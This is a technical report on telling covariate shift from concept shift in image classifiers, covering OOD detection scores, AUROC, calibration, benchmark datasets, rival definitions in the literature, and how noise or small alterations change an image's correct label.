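# Separating covariate shift from concept shift in image classifiers

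## Classifiers, distribution shift and how detectors are graded

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. It learns from a large collection of pictures that people have labelled, and it does well on new pictures that resemble them. New pictures often differ from the training data, for example because the lens is dirty, night has fallen, or an unexpected animal appears. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. It can be in how the pictures look, what they show, or both.

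Suppose a classifier can answer only "dog", "cat" or "horse", and it correctly labels a sharp photograph of a dog. If a faulty lens had blurred the same photograph, the right answer would still be "dog", but the classifier might not recognize it. If the classifier instead received an equally sharp photograph of a fox, taken in the same garden with the same camera and light, every answer it could give would be wrong, because "fox" isn't one of its labels.

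An operator who learns only that an input is unusual can't do much with that information. For the blurred dog, it may make sense to clean the lens, sharpen the image or train the classifier on some blurred pictures, and the answer "dog" might even be good enough to keep. None of that helps with the fox. A person has to look at it, and if foxes keep coming, somebody has to add a class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice as one between denoising an input, discarding it and retraining on it. The same distinction appears in safety engineering. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred camera images among the system faults that change a machine's inputs, and treats a class missing from the training data as a gap in knowledge. *Generalized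 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who uploads a selfie to a food classifier. The classifier should reject the selfie, since no correction to the image would make it a picture of food.

A change like the blur is usually called covariate shift, and a change like the fox is usually called concept shift or semantic shift. Authors differ on the exact definitions, which the next section covers.

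### Two factors of one distribution

Write X for an image and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) records how often each pairing of image and label occurs, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of image arrives, regardless of its label. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", describes how likely each label is to be right for a given image. If 10% of a garden camera's photographs are taken at dusk, and 70% of those show a dog, then 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%, of all its photographs show a dog at dusk.

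Blur changes P(X), because smeared images that were rare in training are now common. It also changes P(Y|X) if it is harsh enough to reduce a dog to a brown smudge that could as well be a cat. The fox introduces a label that was absent from training, but it also changes P(X), because the training set had no pictures of foxes. Yang and colleagues make the general point that a shift in P(Y), the overall mix of labels, naturally triggers a shift in P(X). Neither example is therefore as pure a case of one kind of shift as it first appears, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from that overlap.

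Measuring P(X) directly to see when it changes is very hard for photographs. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and no collection comes near to covering the possible combinations. An ordinary classifier is trained to estimate only P(Y|X). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recalls that the average of the usual training loss is lowest exactly when the classifier's probabilities equal the true P(Y|X). But that average is taken over the training distribution, so training doesn't determine the output for inputs outside it, such as foxes or heavily blurred images.

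### From pixels to probabilities

The classifiers in question are neural networks that work in two stages. A long stack of layers turns the pixels into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, known as the feature vector. The last layer holds one more list of the same length for each class, the class's weights. It multiplies features and weights entry by entry and adds up the products, which yields one raw score per class, the logit. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, the source of much of the framing used here, call such networks softmax-linear models, after the step that comes last. The softmax function raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total:

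probability of class i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

In a toy version with two features, the sharp dog photograph produces the feature vector (3, 4). The weights are (0, 1) for dog, (2, −1) for cat and (−1, 1) for horse. The dog logit is 3×0 + 4×1 = 4, the cat logit is 3×2 − 4×1 = 2, and the horse logit is −3 + 4 = 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the classifier's probabilities are 84% for dog, 11% for cat and 4% for horse. The other two rows below use the same weights, and their features are also invented.

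| Image | Feature vector | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Probabilities (dog, cat, horse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | (3, 4) | 4, 2, 1 | 84%, 11%, 4% |
| Blurred dog | (1.5, 2) | 2, 1, 0.5 | 63%, 23%, 14% |
| Fox | (3.4, 3.7) | 3.7, 3.1, 0.3 | 63%, 35%, 2% |

Because of the exponential, a lead of one point in the logits makes one class 2.7 times as probable as another, and a lead of four points makes it about 55 times as probable. The probabilities must also add up to 100% over the listed labels, so the classifier can't give the fox a low probability for every label, and it assigns most of the 100% to "dog".

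### Scores and thresholds

A detector for unusual inputs needs a score function, which gives each input a single number, and a threshold, which turns that number into a decision. The simplest widely used score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the classifier gives its top class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline. In the table, the MSP is 84% for the sharp dog and 63% for both the blurred dog and the fox. With a threshold of 70%, the detector accepts the sharp dog and flags the other two.

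MSP flags both images but cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift, because it gives them the same score. The blur halved the feature vector's length without changing its direction, whereas the fox changed the direction and barely changed the length. MSP discards this difference, which the two scores of Tian and colleagues, derived later, are meant to detect.

Real detectors behave much like the toy example. Jaziri and colleagues took models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and used several detectors to score different kinds of foreign input, including flipped photographs, photographs slightly tampered with to fool a classifier, butterflies and handwritten digits. Each kind stood well apart from the ordinary photographs, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily with one another. Accuracy dropped markedly when the task was to identify the kind of input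 from its score, even for a small network trained to do it. Flipped and tampered photographs did score closer to the ordinary ones than butterflies and digits did, so the scores give some information about distance from the ordinary photographs, but little about what sort of change produced it.

The same paper proves a more general result. For any single score that can give different images the same value, at least two altered distributions, different from the training distribution and from each other, produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data, so no threshold on that score can tell any of them apart. The proof builds these distributions by reweighting images that share a score. It shows that such distributions exist, but not whether a real camera would ever produce one.

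### Grading a detector with AUROC

The choice of threshold is a trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. For example, three ordinary photographs of known animals, which are in-distribution (ID), might have MSP values of 0.97, 0.84 and 0.60, while three images of foxes, which are out-of-distribution (OOD), might have values of 0.71, 0.63 and 0.40. If the detector flags every image that scores below the threshold, a threshold of 0.50 catches one fox and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 0.70 catches two foxes but wrongly flags one ordinary photograph. At 0.80 the detector catches all three foxes with the same single false alarm, and at 0.90 it wrongly flags a second ordinary photograph without catching any more foxes.

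To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID images that the detector accepts against the share of OOD images that it accepts, for every possible threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here an ID image) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (here an OOD image). Three images of each kind make nine pairs. The ordinary photographs at 0.97 and 0.84 each score higher than all three foxes, while the one at 0.60 scores higher than only the fox at 0.40. The ID image therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 78%. Random guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation 100%.

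AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well even when the scores themselves look absurd. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned the noise to some digit with 91% confidence on average. Yet the AUROC for separating real digits from that noise was 90%, because the real digits mostly scored even higher. Tian and colleagues write in their background section that a score function gives higher values to OOD data, but MSP and the scores they later derive give higher values to in-distribution data. Confusing the two conventions would turn an AUROC of 78% into 22%, so in this report a higher score always means a more familiar input.

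The AUROC also depends on which images count as OOD. Adding a badly blurred image of a dog, with a score of 0.45, to the six images gives twelve pairs whether it counts as ID or OOD. If it counts as OOD, ten of the pairs are wins and the AUROC is 83%. If it counts as ID, only eight are wins and the AUROC falls to 67%, although the detector and its scores haven't changed. Tian and colleagues count corrupted photographs of known classes as OOD, whereas the "full-spectrum" tests in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) count them as ID, so confusing them with new classes lowers a detector's score there. AUROCs computed under these two conventions aren't directly comparable.

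The figure also doesn't reflect how rare the foxes are. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a fox, and the detector catches every fox but also flags 5% of ordinary pictures. By most measures that detector is excellent, yet it raises about fifty false alarms for each fox. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size. For systems that can hurt people, Hodge and colleagues want the requirement to state a false positive rate at a given true positive rate, because developers can't test against a word like "robust".

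### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

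Modern networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy on ordinary test images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which accuracy and calibration both deteriorated under distribution shift. Calibration is a more suitable measure for the blurred dog than for the fox. The classifier's list includes the right answer for the dog, so we can ask whether confidence fell as far as accuracy did. Accuracy on the fox is zero whatever the classifier does, because its class isn't on the list. Tian and colleagues observe that research has divided in the same way, with work on calibration concentrating on changes of style and work on detection concentrating on changes of class.

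### The standard image sets

The experiments in later sections use nine datasets, most of them several years old. Researchers were still testing new detectors on some of these in 2026, including CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet.

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, six animals and four vehicles, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it; dogs are in it and foxes are not.
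- CIFAR-100 has the same format and total, with 600 images in each of 100 other classes, fox included.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains over 600,000 real-world images of digits, also cropped to 32 by 32 pixels, by the count in TensorFlow's catalogue.
- CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 images after artificial damage such as noise, blur or fog, in 15 types at five levels of severity; it comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.
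- ImageNet-1K offers 1.2 million images in 1,000 mutually exclusive classes.
- ImageNet-21K is the full collection behind it, 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes that overlap, so that, as Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, show, one picture of a cow carries the label "cow" and another the label "animal".
- ImageNet-C applies Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 types of damage, again at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images.
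- ImageNet-R gathers 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, had paid annotators and then graduate students check by eye.
- ImageNet-Sketch supplies 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes; where too few survived cleaning by hand, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, made up the number with flipped and rotated copies.

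## Choosing definitions of covariate shift and concept shift

The terms "covariate shift" and "concept shift" come from statistics and research on data streams, where a typical input was a survey answer or a card payment. Their original definitions don't quite fit photographs, and researchers have adapted them in incompatible ways, so the same test set can count as different kinds of shift in different papers. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it seems natural to call the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C a covariate shift and the new classes of CIFAR-100 a concept shift, though these labels depend on the definitions used.

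### Where the definitions come from

In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Hidetoshi Shimodaira considered samples, such as surveys, in which the covariate has a different distribution than in the population. He weighted each observation by the ratio of the population distribution to the sample distribution. If large households make up 20% of a sample but 40% of the population, each large household gets a weight of two. Shimodaira showed that with large samples this ratio is the best weight when the model is too simple to match the true relation between input and output, but a model that can match it does best without weights.

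In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey explains why a correct model of P(Y|X) needs no adjustment when only P(X) changes. If a model predicts lung cancer from smoking habits, a public smoking ban can change P(X) by changing how much people smoke. But one person's risk doesn't depend on how much strangers smoke, so P(Y|X) stays the same.

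The idea of concept shift comes from research on classifiers that learn from a continuing stream of data. The "concept" is the rule to be learned. Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* used the term concept drift for changes in that rule caused by a changing context. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of a reader whose interests change while the supply of news articles stays the same. An article that would once have been labeled "interesting" no longer would be.

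By the early 2010s the vocabulary was in a poor state. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, listed six names for the same basic idea, "fracture points" among them. They also found that some authors required P(Y|X) to stay constant under covariate shift, while one paper required it to change. They proposed these definitions:

- Dataset shift is the general term, for any difference between the training and test versions of P(X,Y).
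- Covariate shift means that P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Prior probability shift, which many authors call label shift, means that P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. P(X|Y) describes what the inputs with a given label look like.
- Concept shift means either that P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, or that P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same.

Which version of concept shift applies depends on the direction of cause and effect. In card fraud, the customer's behaviour (X) determines whether there is fraud (Y), while in medicine, the disease (Y) determines the symptoms (X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only in problems where X determines Y, and prior probability shift only in problems where Y determines X.

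Photographs could belong to either type. The animal in front of the lens causes the pixels, as in the medical case, but the labels usually come from people looking at finished pictures, which is closer to the fraud case. If we say the animal causes the pixels, a blurry lens changes P(X|Y), because dogs now look different, and leaves P(Y) alone. That is concept shift by the 2012 definitions, though nearly everyone working with images calls it covariate shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) questions the value of the causal condition because many real tasks probably mix both directions. It proposes "pure covariate drift" for any case where P(X) changes and P(Y|X) doesn't. Tian and colleagues take their formal definitions from the 2012 paper but also omit the causal condition.

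The 2012 scheme has no name for cases where P(X) and P(Y|X) both change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such cases rarer than the others and impossible to solve. In later work on data streams, *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) finds no reason to believe they are rarer, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) states that the two changes occur together in many applications. The second paper uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y), including a change in P(X) alone.

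### A worked example with two kinds of image

Suppose a garden camera records only the silhouettes of cats and dogs, and each silhouette is either small or large. In the training data, half the silhouettes are small. Cats make up 90% of the small silhouettes and 20% of the large ones, so the overall share of cats is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. A classifier that labels every small silhouette "cat" and every large one "dog" is right 85% of the time.

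| Situation | Share of small silhouettes | Cats among the small | Cats among the large | Share of cats overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 85% |
| Covariate shift | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 82% |
| Concept shift | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Label shift | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 86% |
| New lens | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 70% |

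In the second row, large animals of both species visit more often. P(X) moves from 0.5/0.5 to 0.2/0.8, and the share of cats falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. In the third row, a terrier makes a third of the visits that small cats used to make. Small silhouettes are as common as before, but only 60% of them are cats, and the share of cats falls to 0.40. An operator who sees only that cats have become rarer can't tell which change has happened.

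Label shift makes this worse. In the fourth row cats become rarer, but cats and dogs each look the way they always did, with 82% of cats and 11% of dogs casting small silhouettes. The overall share of cats is 0.34, exactly as under the covariate shift, although P(Y|X) has changed for both sizes. (In their closing summary, Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe prior probability shift as leaving P(Y|X) unchanged, which contradicts their own formal definition and, as this row shows, is not true in general.)

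In the last row, a new wide-angle lens makes half of the large silhouettes, cats and dogs alike, look small. The animals are the same and the share of cats is still 0.55, but accuracy drops to 70%. *Machine Learning Q and AI* mentions that a change in P(X) or P(Y|X) usually changes P(Y) too, but that two changes can cancel, as they do here.

The new lens also fits poorly with the usual idea that a change of style is a covariate shift. Only the camera changed, but P(Y|X) changed too, because a small silhouette now corresponds to a different actual size. Storkey puts such cases in a separate category, "domain shift". There is an underlying input x₀, here the animal's actual size, and the camera records only a transformed version, x = F(x₀). The rule from x₀ to the label stays fixed, but the rule from x to the label changes whenever F does. Storkey's examples include changes of lighting and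 differences in how cameras convert light into pixel brightness.

Other authors classify the same sort of change differently. Hodge and colleagues treat a model trained by day and used at night as a case of covariate shift, with P(Y|X) constant. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing* gives illumination as an example of a hidden context that can abruptly change the description of a class. Hodge and colleagues also list a module that reports Celsius to a system expecting Fahrenheit as a cause of covariate shift. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, because a reading of 30 used to mean frost and now means a hot day, so the right response to the same number has changed.

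Even Moreno-Torres and colleagues get this wrong in one of their illustrations of covariate shift. The inputs of two classes cluster around −1.5 and 1.5, and the second cluster then moves to 0.5. The paper states that P(Y|X) stays the same and that the best boundary between the classes moves. Both can't be true, because the best answer for any input depends only on P(Y|X) at that input. If each cluster is one class and the clusters stay equally large and equally wide, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.5. An input of −0.25, which was more likely to belong to the first class, is then more likely to belong to the second.

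With two silhouettes, an operator could tell covariate shift from concept shift by counting how often each size occurs and labelling a sample of each. Photographs are too varied for that, so researchers have to group them before making comparisons. In choosing the groups, they also decide what counts as style and what counts as content.

### How image research changed the terms

Strict concept shift, with P(X) exactly the same, would require the same photographs to receive different labels. This can happen if, for instance, a company changes its labelling policy, but Tian and colleagues consider it rare for images. They therefore relax the condition from P_train(X) = P_test(X) to P_train(X) ≈ P_test(X), explaining that "superficial, low-level statistics may be retained". Covariate shift then means a non-semantic difference from the training data, and concept shift means a semantic one. New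 classes count as concept shift because the test labels don't overlap with the training labels.

Earlier work sorted test sets into "near" and "far" OOD, largely by how hard they were to detect. With this single scale of difficulty, researchers can't tell whether an image is hard because of its style or its class. The relaxed definition adds a second dimension, which lets researchers vary either style or class while holding the other roughly constant.

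This makes the definition less precise. No photograph of a fox is a photograph of a dog, so the two distributions over whole images hardly overlap, and P(X) is not approximately equal in any ordinary sense. Only summaries such as image size, sharpness and typical colours stay similar. The definition doesn't specify which summaries matter or how close they must be, so two researchers can apply it to the same pair of datasets and reach different conclusions.

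*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu and colleagues, 2020) had already used the plainer terms "semantic" and "non-semantic" shift, which avoid any claim about P(X) or P(Y|X). Yang and colleagues pair covariate shift with semantic shift, which they write as a change in P(Y) and connect with new classes and a different set of labels. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair, and defines semantic shift as P_test(Y) ≠ P_train(Y) with unseen classes in the test data. The inequality alone would also cover the garden where cats fell from 55% to 34%, although no new animal appeared there, so the definition needs the condition about unseen classes to exclude such cases.

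Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, instead describe semantic (or concept) shift as a change in the conditional label distribution, P(Y|X), and credit this scheme to earlier papers, including one by Tian and colleagues. Two papers from the same year therefore use "semantic shift" for different factors of the joint distribution. The December 2025 paper on density estimation uses its terms even more loosely. It defines concept drift as a change in P(Y|X), but then includes a "virtual" kind. Its example, a reader whose interests stay the same while the supply of articles changes, is covariate shift under the 2012 definitions.

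Research on data streams adds more definitions. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses "real drift" only for changes in P(X|Y), which would include the effect of a blurry lens. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) defines real drift as a change in P(Y|X) and says that a change in the number of classes can cause it. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) notes that practitioners disagree about the terms, and treats the appearance of an unseen class of handwritten digit as a change in P(Y).

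Separate names help distinguish three kinds of shift. "Strict concept shift" can mean a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays exactly constant, "semantic shift" can mean the appearance of classes absent from training, and "mixed shift" can mean either of these combined with a change of style. "Concept shift" alone then covers both strict concept shift and semantic shift, as in Tian and colleagues.

### Images that training never covered

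Part of the disagreement over new classes is mathematical rather than terminological. P(Y|X) is the joint probability of an image and a label divided by the probability of the image. Both are zero for an image unlike anything the training distribution produces, so P(Y|X) is undefined. Such an image lies outside the distribution's support.

A lender faces the same problem. If it rejects every applicant below a certain score, it cannot learn from its own records how many of them would have repaid. Moreno-Torres and colleagues discuss this case under the name "censorship". Shimodaira's weights don't help either, because they divide by the training density, which is zero below that score, and because there are no past loans below that score to weight.

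The training data can neither confirm nor refute Tian and colleagues' claim that P_train(Y|X) ≠ P_test(Y|X) for CIFAR-100. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, take the opposite view of the same situation. They study classifiers that keep learning as new data arrive, and call the appearance of new classes "virtual concept drift", in which P(Y) changes but P(Y|X) does not. They use "real concept drift" only for cases where the relation between inputs and labels changes while P(X) stays fixed.

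Both positions make sense, depending on which labels Y may take. If Y includes every label people might give a picture, the correct label for a fox was always "fox", even before foxes appeared in the data. The labelling rule hasn't changed, but the images now include foxes. If Y includes only "dog", "cat" and "horse", the training rule had no correct label for a fox, so a test set that labels it "fox" must use a different rule. The first convention suits a system that will later learn new classes. The second better describes what happens to a fixed classifier, which can only choose from its original labels.

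Lesort and colleagues also equate virtual concept drift with label shift, and describe it as leaving both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) unchanged. The garden example shows that this description fails for ambiguous images, since the proportion of cats among small silhouettes fell from 0.90 to 0.79. The description holds when each image fully determines its label, which is roughly true of clear photographs of single objects and much less true of damaged photographs.

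The blurred dog has a support problem too, though people notice it less. A training set of sharp photographs contains nothing like a heavily blurred one, so the claim that blur leaves P(Y|X) unchanged also goes beyond the training data. The same applies to an example in *Dive into Deep Learning*, where a classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and must then label cartoons. The book calls this covariate shift, and most people would agree, because they would call a cartoon cat a cat. That agreement comes from human judgement about cartoons. People may not agree about a badly corrupted photograph, so they have to check altered images before anyone relies on the old labels.

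### How broad a class is

Whether a shift is semantic or covariate can depend on how the training classes are labeled. A classifier trained on photographs of dogs and vehicles might receive a photograph of a cat. If the dog photographs are labeled "dog", the cat belongs to a new class, and the shift is semantic. If they are labeled "animal", the cat is an unusual example of an existing class, and the shift is a covariate shift.

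The training photographs are the same in both cases. If training starts from the same point, the network's weights are also the same, because the usual training procedure replaces the class names with arbitrary numbers. Any score computed from the network's output will therefore be the same too, so an operator can't use it to determine which description applies. The two cases differ only in what the people who named the classes had in mind.

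Standard datasets have this problem in a milder form. Krizhevsky's description of CIFAR-10 restricts "truck" to big trucks and excludes pickups, while CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks. Under that rule, a pickup is a new class for a CIFAR-10 classifier, though a person would hardly call the answer "truck" a mistake. Yang and colleagues give a similar case with a detector that has to recognize hotdogs and reject everything else. They would want it to treat French and American hotdogs as one concept, which fixes the breadth of the class. They also note that such a detector usually assumes realistic photographs and no sketches, which limits the range of styles.

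Safety engineers write such decisions down in advance in the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system has to work safely. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector for European roads as their example. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, even if the network has never learned it properly. Both signs may be equally unfamiliar to the network, but it has to classify the European sign correctly and only has to respond safely to the Chinese one. The definition of a class is still a choice, but writing down the domain settles that choice before the test results come in, so nobody can change the definition afterwards to excuse a failure.

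### Placing the standard test sets

The table below uses CIFAR-10 as the training set. The third column gives Tian and colleagues' placement. The last two columns apply the other definitions to the same images, ignoring the condition about cause and effect.

| Test set | Difference from CIFAR-10 | Tian and colleagues | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Lesort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Same photographs and labels, with artificial damage | Covariate shift | Covariate shift, provided the old labels still fit | Domain drift (new inputs from known classes) |
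| CIFAR-100 | Other classes, similar style | Concept shift | Covariate shift if the labelling rule covers everything people can name; otherwise an unnamed combination | Virtual concept drift |
| SVHN | Digits, in a very different style | Both | As for CIFAR-100 | Virtual concept drift |

CIFAR-100 is never a concept shift under the strict 2012 definition, because its images differ from those of CIFAR-10. SVHN is little help in separating the two shifts under any of these definitions. A detector that flags house numbers may be responding to the digits, the look of the pictures, or both, and we can't tell which from a high AUROC.

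Before settling on a definition, whoever builds or tests a detector needs answers to some practical questions:

- Does Y cover only the classifier's own labels, or everything a person could name in the picture? This decides whether a fox changes P(Y|X).
- How broad is each class, and did somebody write that down before testing? Without a written rule, the pickup truck can count as a new class or as an odd truck, whichever makes the results look better.
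- Who decides the correct label of an altered image? The label it had before the alteration (the source label) is free, but it may disagree with the label people give when they see only the altered version (the observer label).
- In which respects must P(X) stay similar for a change to count as purely semantic? Image size and camera are easy to match. Background, lighting and the position of the object take more work, and a detector can pick up on any of them.
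- Does a new mix of familiar classes count as a shift? If twice as many dogs arrive as before, every photograph may still be perfectly ordinary, and a detector that scores images one at a time has no reason to flag any of them.

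## Checking whether altered pixels still show the same class

The easiest way to build a test set for covariate shift is to damage labelled photographs and keep their labels. Tian and colleagues count one such set, CIFAR-10-C, as covariate shift, but in an appendix they write that noisy images "often result in concept shift", because noise makes it harder to say which class an image belongs to. They conclude that in images the two shifts "almost always happen at the same time", and offer this as the reason their covariate score and concept score can rise and fall together.

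If they are right, a test set of damaged photographs may mix covariate shift and concept shift, much as SVHN does. The appendix states the argument without deriving it, but a very small example shows why it holds and how much it proves.

### How noise changes P(Y|X)

Take images that consist of a single pixel, and two equally common classes, A and B. The pixel values of class A follow a bell curve centred on +1, those of class B follow one centred on −1, and both curves have variance 0.5. At a pixel value x, the height of A's curve is proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2v), where v is the variance, and the height of B's curve is proportional to exp(−(x + 1)²/2v). The ratio of A's height to B's is exp(2x/v). Since the classes are equally common, the probability of A is A's share of the two heights added together:

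P(A|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/v))

For a pixel value of 1, the exponent is −2/0.5 = −4, and the probability of class A is 0.98.

Now suppose a poor sensor adds random noise with mean zero and variance 1.5. The variances of independent quantities add, so each class keeps its centre but now has variance 2. For the same pixel value of 1, the exponent is −1 and the probability of class A is only 0.73. The labels have not changed, but the noise has pushed some class B pixels up to values where almost all pixels used to be class A.

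| Pixel value | Probability of A without noise | Probability of A with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 2 | above 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 4 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

Both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed, so this is a mixed shift. The bell curves cover every possible value, so P(Y|X) is defined before and after the noise and we can compare the two.

With or without noise, the best rule is to answer A above zero and B below it. This rule is right 92% of the time on clean pixels and 76% on noisy ones. Retraining cannot recover the lost 16 points because the noisy pixel no longer contains the information. A classifier trained on clean pixels would already have the best boundary for noisy ones, but at a noisy pixel value of 1 it would report 98% confidence and be right only 73% of the time, so in this example the change in P(Y|X) appears as overconfidence.

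The argument is much weaker for photographs, because they have many pixels. If ten pixels each carry independent evidence of the same quality, a classifier can average them, which divides the variance by ten. The same noise then lowers the best possible accuracy from almost 100% to about 99%. Real pixels aren't independent or equally informative, but a close-up of a dog still has several features that identify it, such as the ears, snout and legs. Noise that barely affects the close-up can make a distant dog unrecognizable if it covers only a dozen pixels.

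So "almost always" is correct if even a tiny change in P(Y|X) counts as concept shift. The size of the change depends on the images and the damage, so it has to be measured to know whether it matters.

### Two labels for one altered image

Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10-C keep each photograph's source label, the one it had before it was altered, so a photograph of a dog that now looks like a brown smudge is still labeled "dog". An observer label, given by people who see only the altered image, can show that the dog is no longer recognizable.

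In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) assume an "oracle", such as a human judge, who can label any image. They call a change to the pixels "semantic" if it changes the oracle's label and "nuisance" if it doesn't. The definition applies to one image at a time, so the same blur can be a nuisance change to a close-up of a dog and a semantic change to a photo of a distant dog.

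A judge may also be unable to give any label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, allow for this with a "garbage class" for images that nobody can label. With several observers per image, there are three outcomes to distinguish:

- **The class is still clear.** Nearly everyone gives the source label, and the alteration is a covariate shift in the ordinary sense.
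- **The class has become ambiguous.** Observers split between labels or say that they can't tell. This is what happened to the noisy pixel, and the result is a mixed shift.
- **The image shows another class.** Observers agree with each other, but on a label other than the source label. The source label is now a mistake in the test set.

A classifier's accuracy against source labels can't distinguish the last two outcomes from each other or from an ordinary error on a readable image.

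### When a small change produces another class

Researchers have deliberately produced the third outcome with small alterations. In the resulting images, called invariance-based adversarial examples, people see a new class but the classifier's answer stays the same. In the better-known kind of adversarial example, an attacker changes the classifier's answer by making an alteration that people hardly notice.

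A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of handwritten-digit classifiers that first convert every pixel to pure black or white. A "4" can be drawn so that some of its strokes fall just below the cut-off and disappear in the conversion, leaving a "1". A person would call the original drawing a four, but the classifier can't distinguish it from a one.

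Tramèr and colleagues measured how often such changes alter people's answers. They used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their program took a digit, searched for the most similar digit of another class (allowing for small shifts and rotations), and altered the first to look more like the second. One version limited the number of altered pixels. Another let each pixel's value change by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. In the version that limited the number of altered pixels, successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

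| Alteration | Digits with a new agreed label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, by program | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All the observers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness can't explain these results. In the few-pixel test, people agreed on the original label for 34 digits and reached no consensus on 18. With the 55 changed digits, that makes 107 out of 100, so at least one of the published counts must be wrong. Even so, a fair number of digits evidently became ambiguous.

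A classifier's score can depend heavily on which label is counted as correct. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier with a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the classifier's answers matched the source label 96% of the time and the observers' label 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, they matched the observers' label only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the source label stays correct after the change.

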